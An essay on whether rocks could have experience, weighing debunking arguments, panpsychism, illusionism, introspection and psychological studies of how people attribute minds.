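An explanation of why we hold a belief is debunking if it would apply whether or not the belief were true. On one such explanation, rocks seem mindless to us because they don't move by themselves, pursue goals or talk. Rocks with bare experience still wouldn't do any of these things, so they would seem just as mindless.

Let $C$ be the claim that rocks have bare experience, and $E$ the fact that they seem mindless to us. Because $C$ says that rocks *do* have experience, evidence against it has a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose a person starts out 10% confident in $C$, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks that rocks would have a 95% chance of seeming mindless either way. Then

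$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}C \mid E)} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.95} = \frac{1}{9},$$

and the person should remain 10% confident.

Now take the claim that a rock is in pain, again starting at 10%. Pain usually shows. Suppose that a thing in pain has only a 5% chance of seeming painless to a careful observer, while a thing without pain has a 95% chance. The ratio is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the new odds are

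$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{19} = \frac{1}{171}.$$

That is a probability of about 0.6%. Looking at a rock can provide strong evidence that it feels no pain without providing any evidence that it lacks bare experience.

These illustrations are separate, but a single person's opinions have to be consistent. Suppose someone is 10% confident that rocks have some experience, made up of 1% for pain and 9% for experience unlike any we know. With the same figures as before, the fact that rocks seem mindless nearly eliminates the 1% for pain and leaves the 9% almost unchanged. The person's confidence that rocks have any experience falls from 10% to about 9.1%. The intuition is therefore evidence against conscious rocks, but only to the extent that the person expected their experience to be of a detectable kind.

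The calculation about pain assumes that a rock in pain would do something to reveal it. Someone who thinks a rock could be in pain without showing it should use a ratio of 1 for pain as well. A debunker who wants to be sure that rocks aren't suffering needs a reason to treat pain differently from bare experience.

A defender of the intuition can also dispute the 10%. In a reply to a commenter, Pruss suggested that intuitions about consciousness reflect prior probabilities that are part of human nature, and that we have to rely on these to avoid scepticism. On this view, the intuition helps set our initial odds instead of serving as evidence for revising them. A person who starts at 1 in 1,000 will stay there, so the debunking argument gives him no reason to take conscious rocks more seriously. Another commenter objected that these intuitions seem to belong mainly to people trained in Western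 analytic philosophy. Pruss suspected that nearly everyone finds living organisms much more likely to be conscious than rocks, but allowed that he could be wrong.

### From awake adults to rocks

In *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, Roelofs and Buchanan (2018) try to work out what the intuition gets right before deciding what to discard. They think the judgement about rocks is part of a larger pattern, in which people rank things by how likely they are to be conscious.

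| Level | Examples | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awake adult humans | Conscious, and bizarre to deny |
| 2 | Mammals, birds, babies, dreaming adults | Probably conscious |
| 3 | Fish, flies, human fetuses, sleepwalkers | Unsure |
| 4 | Trees, jellyfish, bacteria, people in dreamless sleep | Not conscious, with a little doubt |
| 5 | Rocks, raindrops, radiators | Not conscious, and outlandish to suggest |

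People draw the line between conscious and unconscious things in different places, but they usually rank those things in the same order. It would be surprising to meet someone who thought plants were conscious but fish weren't. Roelofs and Buchanan call this pattern the "Great Chain of Being" intuition, after the traditional European ranking of creatures, though they don't adopt its religious or metaphysical claims. Every panpsychist disagrees with the bottom of the table, which puts electrons at level 5. "Universalist" panpsychists go further and say that rocks and all other large objects are conscious too.

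People can give reasons for judging that cats are conscious and rocks aren't, such as that cats learn from the past and respond to their surroundings in pursuit of a goal, while rocks do neither. But if we ask why such behaviour is evidence of consciousness, the typical answer is that the things we think are conscious tend to behave that way and the others don't. The judgements therefore support one another, but there is little independent evidence for the overall pattern. Kennaway's observation that brain damage impairs consciousness provides some such evidence. It shows that the brain matters to consciousness in creatures that have brains, but it doesn't show that things without brains have no experience.

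### Why we can't simply dismiss the intuition

Roelofs and Buchanan think that how far we should trust the pattern depends on why we have it. A "vindicating" explanation of a belief has to mention the thing the belief is about. To explain why someone sees a chair, we have to mention light coming from the chair. But if someone hallucinates a pink elephant after several nights without sleep, we can explain it by tiredness and brain chemistry without mentioning any elephants. That explanation is "debunking", so the experience is no reason to believe in the elephant.

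Many explanations are mixed. People see colours well in white light, but under pure red light a white surface and a red one look the same, so the explanation of colour vision supports trusting it only in some conditions. Roelofs and Buchanan call such explanations "circumscribed". In other cases people reliably detect something, but it isn't what they think it is. Many of us can tell who is "cool", and coolness seems to be a quality of the person. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that we are really detecting a social relation: how the person's self-presentation compares with the standards of the people around them. Roelofs and Buchanan call this a "paraphrasing" explanation, because it keeps the judgement but changes what we take it to be about.

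Roelofs and Buchanan reject the purely debunking explanation that would justify Tononi's distrust of intuition because, they argue, the rock intuition comes from mindreading, the everyday capacity to judge what others feel, want and think. If we look at a person and ask what she is feeling, an answer comes to mind at once. If we ask the same question about a rock, the immediate answer is "nothing". When a friend falls over, bleeds and cries, we infer that he is in pain from the generalisation that people often cry when they are in pain. Roelofs and Buchanan doubt that this generalisation is initially any more plausible than "toasters feel nothing", so they question why we should trust it if we reject the claim about toasters.

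A sceptic might answer that we should help the friend anyway, because ignoring real pain would be worse than wasting help on an automaton. But by the same reasoning, we should paint our tables red in case they suffer agony otherwise. We don't, and to justify this we have to say that the possibility is too improbable to act on, which is itself a judgement about which things have feelings.

The objection works against someone who rejects mindreading altogether, but it's less effective against a selective critic. Our friends have bodies and brains like ours and, unlike rocks, can correct us when we misjudge them. Someone could trust mindreading about people for these reasons and distrust it about rocks, much as we trust our eyes in daylight but not under a red lamp. Roelofs and Buchanan end up with a selective view of their own. They have shown that a critic of the intuition must explain why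 mindreading would work for people and fail for rocks.

### Why we might notice only familiar experiences

Their explanation has two premises. The first, the "invisibility of unfamiliar states", is that our intuitions about other beings respond only to kinds of experience we have had ourselves. The second, "epistemic atomism", is that we judge whether a thing is conscious mainly by detecting particular experiences in it, such as pain or attention, and inferring from them that it is conscious.

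The argument starts with a hypothetical "alien being" whose experiences are unlike ours in every respect except that they are experiences.

1. We haven't had any experience of the kinds that the alien being has.
2. So, by the invisibility of unfamiliar states, it won't seem to us to have any particular experience.
3. By epistemic atomism, a thing seems conscious to us only if we first detect some particular experience in it. So the alien being won't seem conscious at all.
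4. A thing with no experience won't seem conscious either.
5. So when a thing seems unconscious, this doesn't help us tell whether it has no experience or only alien experience.

Roelofs and Buchanan conclude that intuitions that something is conscious are generally reliable and that intuitions that something isn't are generally unreliable. They call this the "asymmetry principle". For example, if a dog seems to be in pain, and we are good at recognising pain, then it probably is in pain and therefore conscious. The principle explains why a debunker might use a ratio of 1 for bare experience and 1 to 19 for pain.

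The first premise fits Nagel's point that we can't fully understand experiences too different from our own. Roelofs and Buchanan also cite evidence that people routinely overestimate how similar others are to themselves. They admit that familiarity comes in degrees. We don't know what a bat's sonar feels like, but we can tell that it is probably a kind of perception, because we perceive things too. Someone who has watched one animal for years may pick up cues that the rest of us miss. The premise is most plausible for beings that have nothing in common with us, which are the cases the argument depends on.

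Epistemic atomism also rules out a separate way of detecting consciousness itself, whatever form it takes. People sometimes watch a strange creature and feel sure that something is going on inside it without knowing what. Roelofs and Buchanan answer that we have already recognised something familiar in these cases. We see that the creature moves on purpose and responds to its surroundings, and we suppose that some desires or plans connect the two. If it did nothing that looked like perceiving or acting, we wouldn't have the feeling. They add that all experiences might share some further feature that we can always detect, but their opponents would have to identify it.

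Both premises seem plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. People overestimate how much others resemble them, which shows that they misjudge unfamiliar feelings, but not that they can't notice them at all. The phrase "generally unreliable" could also mislead. How often negative intuitions are wrong depends on how many alien beings there are, and if there are none, everyone who judges rocks unconscious is right. The argument shows only that people would have the same intuition either way. This is enough for Roelofs and Buchanan, who aim to answer an objection to panpsychism and leave the case for it to other arguments. Because people can also attribute minds too hastily, Roelofs and Buchanan limit the positive half of the principle to adults who think about the case and understand how the thing works.

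On this view, the ranking is a good guide to how closely a thing's experience resembles ours. A panpsychist can agree that a fly's experience is probably more like ours than a plant's, but less than a cat's. Ranking rocks at the bottom would then mean that they have nothing resembling human experience, and panpsychists never claimed that they do.

### Conscious particles in an unconscious rock

Panpsychists can also keep the rock intuition by saying that particles are conscious but rocks aren't. On this "restrictive" panpsychism, only some combinations of particles are conscious, including humans and many animals. Our intuitions would then be right about large objects and wrong mainly about fundamental particles, which nobody encounters in daily life.

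It is hard to say which combinations qualify as conscious. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch says that a conscious thing must be fundamental or otherwise "properly unified", but leaves open what unifies it. Roelofs and Buchanan consider three answers.

- If life is what unifies a thing, then sponges and bacteria are conscious, and no machine ever could be.
- If integrated information is what matters, a large enough grid of logic gates is more conscious than a person.
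- If a conscious whole must have causal powers that go beyond those of its parts, we don't know what the theory implies, since perhaps even humans have no such powers.

Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, add that a panpsychist could borrow a criterion from almost any other theory of consciousness, such as the capacity for flexible learning. A panpsychist who requires life will count a houseplant as conscious, but one who requires integrated information will probably say that each cell has its own experience and the plant has none, because the cells are more integrated than the whole.

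Any exact boundary will also look arbitrary. Suppose a thing has to be cohesive to be conscious as a whole. Even a heap of sand holds together a little through friction and gravity, so the theory needs a threshold, and a slightly different one would seem just as reasonable. Two systems just either side of the threshold would behave almost identically, so it would be hard to see how being conscious as a whole affected what a system did.

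Most everyday boundaries are harmlessly vague. For example, there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but we can describe every borderline case completely by counting hairs, and the vagueness lies in how we use the word "bald". Roelofs and Buchanan argue that panpsychists can't treat consciousness this way, because they regard it as fundamental and so have no more basic terms in which to describe the borderline cases. A boundary between conscious wholes and other wholes also undermines one of panpsychism's attractions. Evolution and fetal growth are so gradual that it's hard to find a moment when experience could have begun. Panpsychists avoid this problem by saying that experience was there all along, but if only some wholes are conscious, there must still be a moment when the whole animal's experience began.

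Restrictive panpsychists also need to explain why they trust one part of common sense and not another. We intuitively expect a conscious thing to be unified and to behave intelligently. A rock is neither unified nor intelligent. A particle is unified but not intelligent, so these panpsychists have to accept the intuition about unity and reject the one about intelligence. Roelofs and Buchanan know of no full defence of this choice, and they disagree about whether keeping the intuition that rocks are not conscious is worth the drawbacks.

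Universalists avoid drawing a boundary by accepting that nearly everything is conscious. Roelofs, a universalist, allows that a collection whose parts didn't interact at all might lack a unified consciousness. But gravity makes everything interact, so in practice the exception excludes nothing. Roelofs would therefore have to answer much as Signer did about two thirds of a rock. A panpsychist has to either draw an arbitrary line or attribute experience to every handful of gravel.

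### Whether anything is left to attribute

The asymmetry principle leaves open only the possibility of experience unlike anything we know. On this account, a rock's experience would include no pain, perception, attention or desire. The philosopher Keith Frankish doubts that anything remains once we take these away.

In *The mental life of mountains*, a 2022 essay in New Humanist magazine, Frankish starts from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does. Signals from the nose cause the experience of smelling a rose, which produces memories, beliefs and desires about roses. Panpsychists think the experience also has a feel, which belongs to the brain state in itself, apart from its causes and effects. They have to separate the feel from the effects because an electron has no brain to process information and could have only the feel.

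Frankish asks how anyone could be aware of such a feel. One part of the brain can monitor another by detecting its physical characteristics and its effects. But the feel is supposed to be what the state is like apart from these, so no monitoring system could detect it. A person's visual cortex might know what it's like to see red while the person didn't, which Frankish considers absurd. Panpsychists reply that we are aware of the feel simply by being in the state. He answers that being in a state is different from knowing that one is in it, and that panpsychists haven't explained how we get from the first to the second.

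In *Panpsychism and the Depsychologization of Consciousness* (2021), Frankish adds that panpsychism puts consciousness in a "metaphysical limbo" where it can have no psychological significance for living things. He would rather give up the idea that an experience has a feel separate from its effects on the mind. In the New Humanist essay, he suggests that people who describe how an experience feels may be talking, vaguely, about those many effects. This is a form of illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness, as introspection presents it, does not exist.

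If Frankish is right, the debunking argument fails. A rock has none of the relevant effects, so it has no hidden experience for our intuitions to miss. Anything that had them would usually show it in its behaviour, and the ratio for experience of any kind would be closer to the 1 to 19 for pain.

Panpsychists can reply that they don't separate experience from psychology as completely as Frankish suggests. Roelofs and Kuske report that many panpsychists think how a system functions corresponds systematically to the kind of experience it has. On this view, function determines what an experience is like, but a thing doesn't need any particular function to have some experience. A person with a broken leg is in a state that functions as pain, and it feels like pain. Nothing in a rock functions that way, so the rock has no pain, though it may have some other experience. This gives debunkers the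 reason they needed to treat pain differently from bare experience. It also rules out Pruss's theory that a rock feels everything at once.

The reply is less helpful about what experience the rock does have. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the possible suffering of very simple systems, has suggested that electrons have something crudely like a pain response, because they "notice" and avoid one another. Roelofs and Kuske answer that the electron's movement would fit several explanations equally well. It might move away from its neighbour because closeness hurts, because distance is pleasant, or because it enjoys being pushed. When a thing does so little, we can't tell from its function which experience it has. Panpsychists can say that there is still an answer which we can't discover, or that the electron's experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, while Frankish would say that there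 is nothing to discover.

The panpsychists' answer at least makes sense if we have a concept of experience that doesn't involve any function. Roelofs and Buchanan think we do, because each of us can define consciousness from our own case. Frankish doubts that attending to our states reveals any feature that is independent of function. He thinks experience seems to involve more than its effects because we are unaware of how complex the underlying processes are. Whether a rock could have experience without any function then depends partly on how much introspection reveals about our own experience.

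Roelofs (2020) discusses the objection that human experience doesn't seem to consist of countless tiny experiences, as many panpsychists say it does. Panpsychists can't easily answer that introspection is too rough to settle the question, because physicalists could then say the same about the impression that experience is something more than physical processes. That impression is one of the main reasons people become panpsychists.

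## The symmetry objection: introspection fails in our own case too

Signer's remark about red and blue was one sentence in a long reply, and it left several steps to the reader. Just before it, Signer had argued that everything Kennaway observed about rocks, dogs and people was a matter of behaviour, which physics can explain. Only an intuition was left to support his denial. With the missing steps added, the argument runs:

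1. Kennaway's only ground for saying that rocks have no experience is an intuition.
2. Suppose he has this intuition because he can't imagine what it is like to be a rock.
3. When he imagines what it is like to be himself, he doesn't get a precise picture either. For example, he can't say exactly when his experience changed from red to blue.
4. He does have experience.
5. So a person can fail to model an experience precisely even though the experience is there.
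6. So, if the supposition in step 2 is right, his inability to imagine a rock's experience is weak evidence that it has none.

Signer's conclusion in step 6 only removes one possible reason for denying that rocks have experience. Someone could go further and argue that if people model even their own experience badly, we should doubt every judgement that a thing has none. A more radical critic could argue that introspection is too poor to serve as the baseline for judging everything else, so we would also have to doubt our judgements that other things *are* conscious.

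### What it shows that we can't imagine being a rock

Kennaway can't easily reject step 6, because he had already used the principle behind it. Earlier in the thread under *Consciousness Actually Explained*, Signer appealed to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no experience. Kennaway answered that what he can conceive is a fact about him, not about the world. For example, he can conceive of the millionth digit of pi being any digit, though only one is possible. The same principle should apply to what he can't conceive.

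The philosopher Patricia Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, responded to people who can't imagine how pain could consist in the activity of neurons. She said she couldn't imagine how brains control body temperature, and suspected that this was "a relatively uninteresting psychological fact about me". People once couldn't imagine that a living thing could consist of dead molecules. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asked whether one could imagine a stone having consciousness, and suggested that if somebody could, it might only prove that such "image-mongery" is of no interest.

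A defender of the intuition can reply that having an imprecise model is very different from having none. A person who can't time the change from red to blue still knows that he saw red and then blue, whereas he has no model of a rock's experience. His own case gives him an example of an experience he models roughly, but not of one he doesn't model at all, so step 5 doesn't establish step 6.

An objector can answer that experiences get harder to imagine as the creature gets less like us. Wittgenstein remarked that imagining even another person's pain is harder than it looks, because we have to imagine a pain we don't feel on the model of one we do. A bat's experience of sonar is harder still to imagine, yet we don't conclude that bats have no experience. We should therefore expect to be unable to imagine a rock's experience, whether or not it has any.

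But this answer makes the comparison with introspection almost unnecessary.

 

Imagine a man whose flat is so dimly lit that he can't make out the exact colour of his own carpet. He shouldn't conclude that the locked flat next door has no carpet just because he can't see one. But the reason is the wall between the flats, which would block his view even if his own lights were on. Likewise, someone with perfect introspection still couldn't imagine being a rock. Step 6 is probably true, but steps 3 to 5 do little to support it.

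### Kennaway's stated reasons

Step 2 is also doubtful. Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and comments that one might as well ascribe them to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, he says, the difficulty vanishes and pain seems able to get "a foothold". Hardly anyone can imagine what it is like to be a fly. If this inability were enough to make a thing seem mindless, flies would seem as mindless as stones. Something else, perhaps the wriggling, must explain why they don't.

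Signer could replace step 2 with the intuition's actual cause and argue that this cause would also operate whether or not rocks had experience. That may well be right, but it is the ordinary debunking argument, which needs no premise about introspection.

Kennaway doesn't mention imagining a rock when he gives his own reasons. One of them is that he sees no reason to think rocks have experience. This justifies not believing that they do, but he also said he was "quite sure" that they don't. Knowing nothing about a stranger's house doesn't justify being sure it has no piano, though you can be sure there is no piano inside a boulder, because that was very unlikely to begin with. Kennaway treats experience in a rock like the piano in the boulder, so he needs a reason to think it was very unlikely from the start.

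Kennaway might find that reason in his observation that everything he considers conscious has a brain. If all conscious things have brains, then rocks aren't conscious. But he surveyed only the things he already considered conscious, which excluded rocks from the start.

He also said that an explanation must cover negative cases as well as positive ones, and accused theorists of failing the Wason selection task. Each card in this puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you have to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. You need to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but many people turn over the even numbers instead of the odd ones. Similarly, someone who thinks that consciousness is existence should check things that exist but seem unconscious, such as rocks. This is good advice about testing theories, but nobody can directly check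 whether a rock is conscious.

Kennaway took it as good evidence that a behaviour didn't involve consciousness if engineers could duplicate it with a kind of machine they knew how to build in 2022, without AI techniques. A rock fails this test about as clearly as anything could. But the rule works only if the machine isn't conscious, and Signer had said near the start that all our software is conscious. The rule does show that such behaviour gives us no need to suppose there is experience behind it.

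His last complaint was that "consciousness is existence" predicts nothing, and that we would go on grinding up rocks for concrete as before. Signer could say the same about "rocks have no experience", since the two of them expect the same results from every experiment on a rock. The complaint is a reason not to adopt Signer's theory, but it doesn't justify being sure that the theory is false. The symmetry objection therefore doesn't undermine Kennaway's stated reasons, though none of them seems strong enough to support his confidence.

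### Doubting every negative judgement

In Signer's example, someone who dates the change from red to blue half a second too late is wrong about when an experience occurred but right that it occurred. To cast doubt on judgements that a thing has no experience, an objector needs cases in which people miss an experience altogether.

Schwitzgebel asks whether you constantly feel your feet in your shoes. If people do, those who deny it are failing to notice one of their own experiences, so this might be a case where introspection fails. Even then, they miss only one experience among many, and they still know that they are conscious.

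Dreamless sleep is a better example for the objector. Kennaway said that he lacks a sense of his own presence only in dreamless sleep. He presumably believes this because he has nothing to report when he wakes, but he would also have nothing to report if he had a faint experience and didn't remember it. Flaws in introspection and memory therefore cast doubt more directly on this judgement than on his judgement about rocks, since he can't introspect a rock at all. On Signer's theory, the sleeper must have some experience all night, because he exists all night.

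A general doubt about negative judgements would also extend to corpses and numbers. Nobody can imagine being a corpse or the number seven. If our inability to imagine this is only weak evidence that they aren't conscious, perhaps we should leave open whether a corpse is in pain. But Wittgenstein observed that a corpse seems to us "quite inaccessible to pain", and most people would reject an argument for reconsidering this.

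The objector can answer that we have other evidence about corpses. Pain in humans depends on activity in the nervous system, which has stopped in a corpse. Numbers don't have nervous systems, or any states that change. These replies are sensible, but an objector who makes them gives up the general doubt. If we can judge that a corpse feels no pain without trying to imagine being one, we may be able to judge that a rock feels none either. Whether there is bare experience is an equally open question for corpses and rocks.

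Kennaway pointed out a further problem for Signer's theory. If consciousness is existence, the integers ought to be conscious, because they exist. Signer had called existence part of the physical picture of the world, which might exclude integers, but didn't address the example.

Another commenter, TAG, raised the common intuition that simple things aren't conscious. Signer replied that the reasons behind it could just as easily indicate a different kind of consciousness. Kennaway compared this to the naive defence of religion that God is good in ways we can't understand, despite all the evil in the world. The comparison is fair in that someone could give Signer's reply about anything, including a corpse or a chair. But evil counts against a good God because we would expect such a God to prevent it, whereas nobody has said what we should expect a rock with bare experience to do.

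### Giving up one's own case as the baseline

Kennaway himself gave a reason to distrust the baseline. He wrote that the words people use about their consciousness point to a place that only they can see. If he interpreted those words by what he would mean by them, he might be trying to find his way around Berlin with a map of London. He suspected that people differ far more inwardly than outwardly. If his own experience is such a poor guide to other humans, it seems unlikely to help with rocks.

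Wittgenstein described a community in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, so the contents could all be different, and some boxes could be empty. He asked how anyone could generalise so irresponsibly from one case. He used the story mainly to argue that "pain" doesn't get its meaning by naming a private object, but it also raises the same problem as McKenty's kettle. More precise introspection wouldn't solve that problem, because a person who knew his own beetle in perfect detail would still have seen only one.

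The symmetry objection can't support abandoning introspection entirely, because step 4 relies on it. Kennaway knows through introspection that he has experience. If we stopped trusting him about that, his trouble with red and blue would no longer be an example of someone failing to model an experience he really has. Signer never questioned step 4. The objection works only if introspection can establish that there is experience while getting its details wrong. This is quite possible, just as a man who hears a band through a wall can be sure there is music without being able to count the instruments.

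A more determined critic could treat step 4 as a temporary assumption. Perhaps we can trust introspection until its own results discredit it, just as we can use a map until we discover that it's wrong. But an error about timing isn't enough to discredit introspection. The critic would have to show that it can be wrong about whether there is any experience, as illusionists believe it is about phenomenal consciousness.

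Wittgenstein thought that a similar doubt about pain made no sense. If a man said he knew what "pain" meant but wasn't sure whether he was in pain, we wouldn't know what to make of his words. Churchland was more willing to let science overrule introspection. People improved their understanding of the outside world by learning to separate appearance from reality, and she expected them to do the same for the inner one. The brain didn't evolve to know itself as a neurophysiologist knows it, but she thought it could learn to. On her view, we can keep introspection as a starting point while revising what it tells us. To find its errors, though, we need some other way of learning about our mental states.

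### Signer's case for conscious rocks

Even if the symmetry objection succeeds, it provides no evidence that rocks have experience. Suppose someone starts 1% confident that they do, which is odds of 1 to 99. He decides that his inability to imagine their experience is ten times as likely if they have none, which reduces the odds to 1 to 990, or about 0.1%. If the objection persuades him that this inability is no evidence either way, he returns to 1%, and he needs a separate argument to go higher.

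Signer argued that people who call consciousness mysterious conflate two questions. One is about differences, such as why dogs differ from rocks, waking from dreamless sleep, and red from blue. This is a question for physics and neuroscience, and the answers, though incomplete, aren't mysterious in principle. The other is why there is any experience at all. If consciousness is existence, you have experience because you exist, and the hard problem disappears. But then rocks have experience too. Signer thought Kennaway would accept this if he believed that the hard problem would really go away.

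One argument for the identity uses zombies. An imaginary zombie has whatever physical property we pick out as the source of human consciousness, yet it isn't conscious. Signer concluded that the difference between us and zombies is that zombies don't exist. But an imaginary loaf of bread, physically identical to a real one, can't feed anybody, and it too differs from the real loaf only in not existing. Nobody would infer that being nourishing is the same thing as existing, or that rocks are nourishing. To feed someone, a loaf must both exist and be made of something edible. Consciousness could likewise require both existence and a brain.

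Signer also asked Kennaway to picture his consciousness as a magical inner fire, and to suppose that someone takes him apart into protons and neutrons, makes a rock out of them, and later turns the rock back into him. Signer argued that it would be too magical for the fire to vanish and then return, so the rock must have had something like it all along. Kennaway answered that he would be dead at that point, and that on physicalist assumptions the restored person would be a re-creation. A simpler answer is that a clock stops telling the time when taken apart and tells it again when reassembled, because telling the time depends on how the parts fit together. Signer's argument works only if experience doesn't depend on arrangement in the same way, which is what the two disagreed about.

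Kennaway said that believing rocks are conscious because it would make a problem easier is wishful thinking. Signer replied that it is wishful only if one ignores or contradicts observations. Signer has a point, since people often accept a theory because it explains something that its rivals don't. Kennaway's charge is fair only if the theory doesn't explain anything.

Churchland describes what makes an identity worth accepting. Scientists say that temperature *is* the average energy of moving molecules, not that moving molecules cause it. She found this mistake in a microwave cookbook, which said that microwaves make the water molecules in food move faster and bump into one another, and that the resulting friction causes heat. Scientists prefer the identity because it makes combustion, conduction and the warmth of the Sun much easier to explain together. A gas gets hotter as its molecules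 speed up, but a person exists just as much under anaesthesia as when awake, so existence can't explain why the two states differ. Signer leaves all such differences to neuroscience, so the identity itself doesn't explain any of them.

Several people in the thread made related objections. TAG said that a real reduction of consciousness would let us predict what someone experiences from the activity of their neurons. Yair Halberstadt wrote that computers seemed like magic to him until he read how they work, and then he felt that a more intelligent version of himself could have predicted them. But if he weren't conscious, he wrote, nothing in this theory would lead him to predict that anyone else was.

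Signer could answer that the theory was only meant to remove a confusion, which doesn't require new predictions. It may do that for some readers, but people can stop being puzzled without learning anything, so its success with those readers is little evidence that rocks have experience.

### Fire and rust

Kennaway's requirement about rocks was less strict than it first sounded, because he allowed that an investigation might find the process behind consciousness where nobody had suspected it. This had happened with fire. Chemists found that burning is a reaction with oxygen, and that the same kind of reaction occurs when iron rusts and when animals use their food. One could call rusting a kind of fire, though it is very unlike a burning building, and most things aren't fire.

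On this account, a good enough theory could overrule the intuition about rocks, but its supporters would have to identify a process in clear cases and then detect it in new ones by some independent means, as the chemists did. The chemists' theory also excludes many things. Kennaway thought "consciousness is existence" was more like the old formula "all is fire", which gave people no idea what to expect and which later observation showed to be false.

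Signer replied that the comparison fails. Nobody kept asking why oxidation should be fire once chemists understood it, but people keep asking why a brain process should involve any experience, however much they learn about the process. Signer inferred that more observations wouldn't help and that the confusion must lie in how we think about the question.

Signer may be right that detecting more processes in the brain won't show which ones involve experience. But then we can't use the method chemists used to connect rust with flames, which relied on measuring oxygen in both. If no measurement bears on whether a process involves experience, we can't discover experience in rocks by finding something there that we have already found in ourselves.

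### What the objection depends on

Some of the disagreement depends on facts about human psychology that Signer and Kennaway didn't investigate. If people find rocks mindless because they can't imagine being one, step 2 is true. If they are instead responding to stillness and silence, or reasoning from what they know about brains, the accuracy of their introspection matters much less.

Step 3 rests on a single example, and a brief error about timing would be a minor fault. It would be more serious if people were often wrong about what they are currently seeing, feeling or thinking. The kind of error also matters. If someone leaves things out of a report, he may be missing experiences that he really has, which would help the objector, but reporting more than is there gives no example of a missed experience.

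Finally, researchers may be able to correct errors in introspective reports by checking them against other evidence. The human case could then remain a usable baseline despite its faults. But if every check depends on further introspective reports, researchers may never find out how inaccurate that baseline is.

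## What leads people to grant or deny consciousness

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly as people who chased, fought and hid from one another. The students didn't need to imagine being a triangle to see it as alive. If people judge rocks in the same way, rocks seem mindless mainly because they don't move as the triangles did, rather than because a rock's experience is hard to imagine.

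The debunking argument works only if people attribute consciousness using cues that a rock would lack even if it had bare experience.

### Experience and agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people online to compare 13 characters, two at a time, on a five-point scale. The characters included adults, a baby, a fetus, a dog, a chimpanzee, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its face and voice. Each survey had one question, either about a mental capacity, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain or of making plans, or about another judgement, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and 6 other judgements.

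They then found that two underlying dimensions were enough to account for the ratings of all 18 capacities. The first, which they called Experience, was closest to hunger, fear and pain, and the second, Agency, was closest to self-control, morality and memory. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reports that the two together accounted for 97% of the variation.

Consciousness didn't belong clearly to either dimension. A capacity's "loading" on a dimension is the correlation between the two across the characters, and its square is the share of the variation in the capacity's ratings that the dimension accounts for. Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on Experience and 0.15 on Agency, so Experience accounts for about 94% of the variation in hunger ratings and Agency for about 2%. Consciousness had loadings of 0.71 and 0.69, so the two dimensions account for about 50% and 48%. A character's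 rating for consciousness therefore followed its apparent self-control about as closely as its apparent hunger. The respondents weren't rating bare experience, perhaps partly because Gray and colleagues defined consciousness for them as "having experiences and being aware of things", and awareness could suggest intelligence.

The characters didn't include a rock or any other ordinary lifeless object. Respondents also rated the characters only relative to each other, so the results show how people rank them but not which ones they think have no experience at all. A respondent who thought that neither the frog nor the robot could feel pain would choose "both equally", and so would one who thought they both felt it intensely.

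Weisman and colleagues later changed the design by asking each participant to rate just one being, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of capacities. According to Reuter, this produced three groups of capacities instead of two: bodily states such as hunger and pain, social emotions such as pride and embarrassment, and a third group that included seeing, remembering and choosing. Seeing and pain thus fell into different groups, although philosophers usually treat seeing a colour and feeling a pain as two standard examples of experience.

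### Eyes, movement and response

Rankings don't show which features of a thing make it seem conscious. In 2011, Arico, Fiala and colleagues, in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, proposed that a few simple features account for most of the impression. On their "AGENCY model", we are automatically inclined to attribute conscious states to anything that has eyes, moves in a distinctive way or interacts with its surroundings. We can still decide on reflection that it has none, but we have to overcome that inclination to do so.

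Arico and colleagues tested this by asking people to say quickly, yes or no, whether various things, including insects and plants, had particular mental properties. Participants attributed conscious states only to things that typically have the simple features. They also took longer to deny conscious states to those things. The researchers had predicted this delay because a person who says that an insect feels nothing would have to suppress the automatic response.

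The delay may also occur just because the question is harder. Most people take longer to decide that 91 isn't a prime number than that 90 isn't, but they have no automatic urge to call 91 prime. Whether insects feel pain is also a harder question than whether plants do, so people might hesitate over it without suppressing any such urge.

If the model is right, it explains why the intuition that rocks aren't conscious feels so immediate. Rocks have none of the features that lead people to attribute consciousness, so people don't have to overcome any inclination to say rocks are conscious. The model would also explain why Wittgenstein's wriggling fly seems capable of pain and his stone doesn't, which counts against the idea that the intuition comes from a failure of imagination.

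But the model describes a first reaction. Kennaway gave reasons for his judgement, including that everything he considers conscious has a brain. A speeded task can't show how much such reasons affect people's judgements when they have time to think.

### What a thing is made of

Companies pursue goals and respond to events, but they have no bodies. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz used them to test whether people care what a thing is made of. As Reuter describes the experiment, participants rated how natural sentences sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 on average, but "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute plans and attitudes to a company but not feelings, because it lacks the right biological make-up.

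However, only the first of the two sentences says what the regret is about. When Arico used matched sentences, the word "feeling" no longer made any difference, but a phrase such as "about the court's ruling" made a large one. People still found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call a man named Donald upset, though mainly when the sentence didn't say why. Reuter thinks researchers now broadly agree that physical make-up is a central factor in these judgements, but notes that some disagree.

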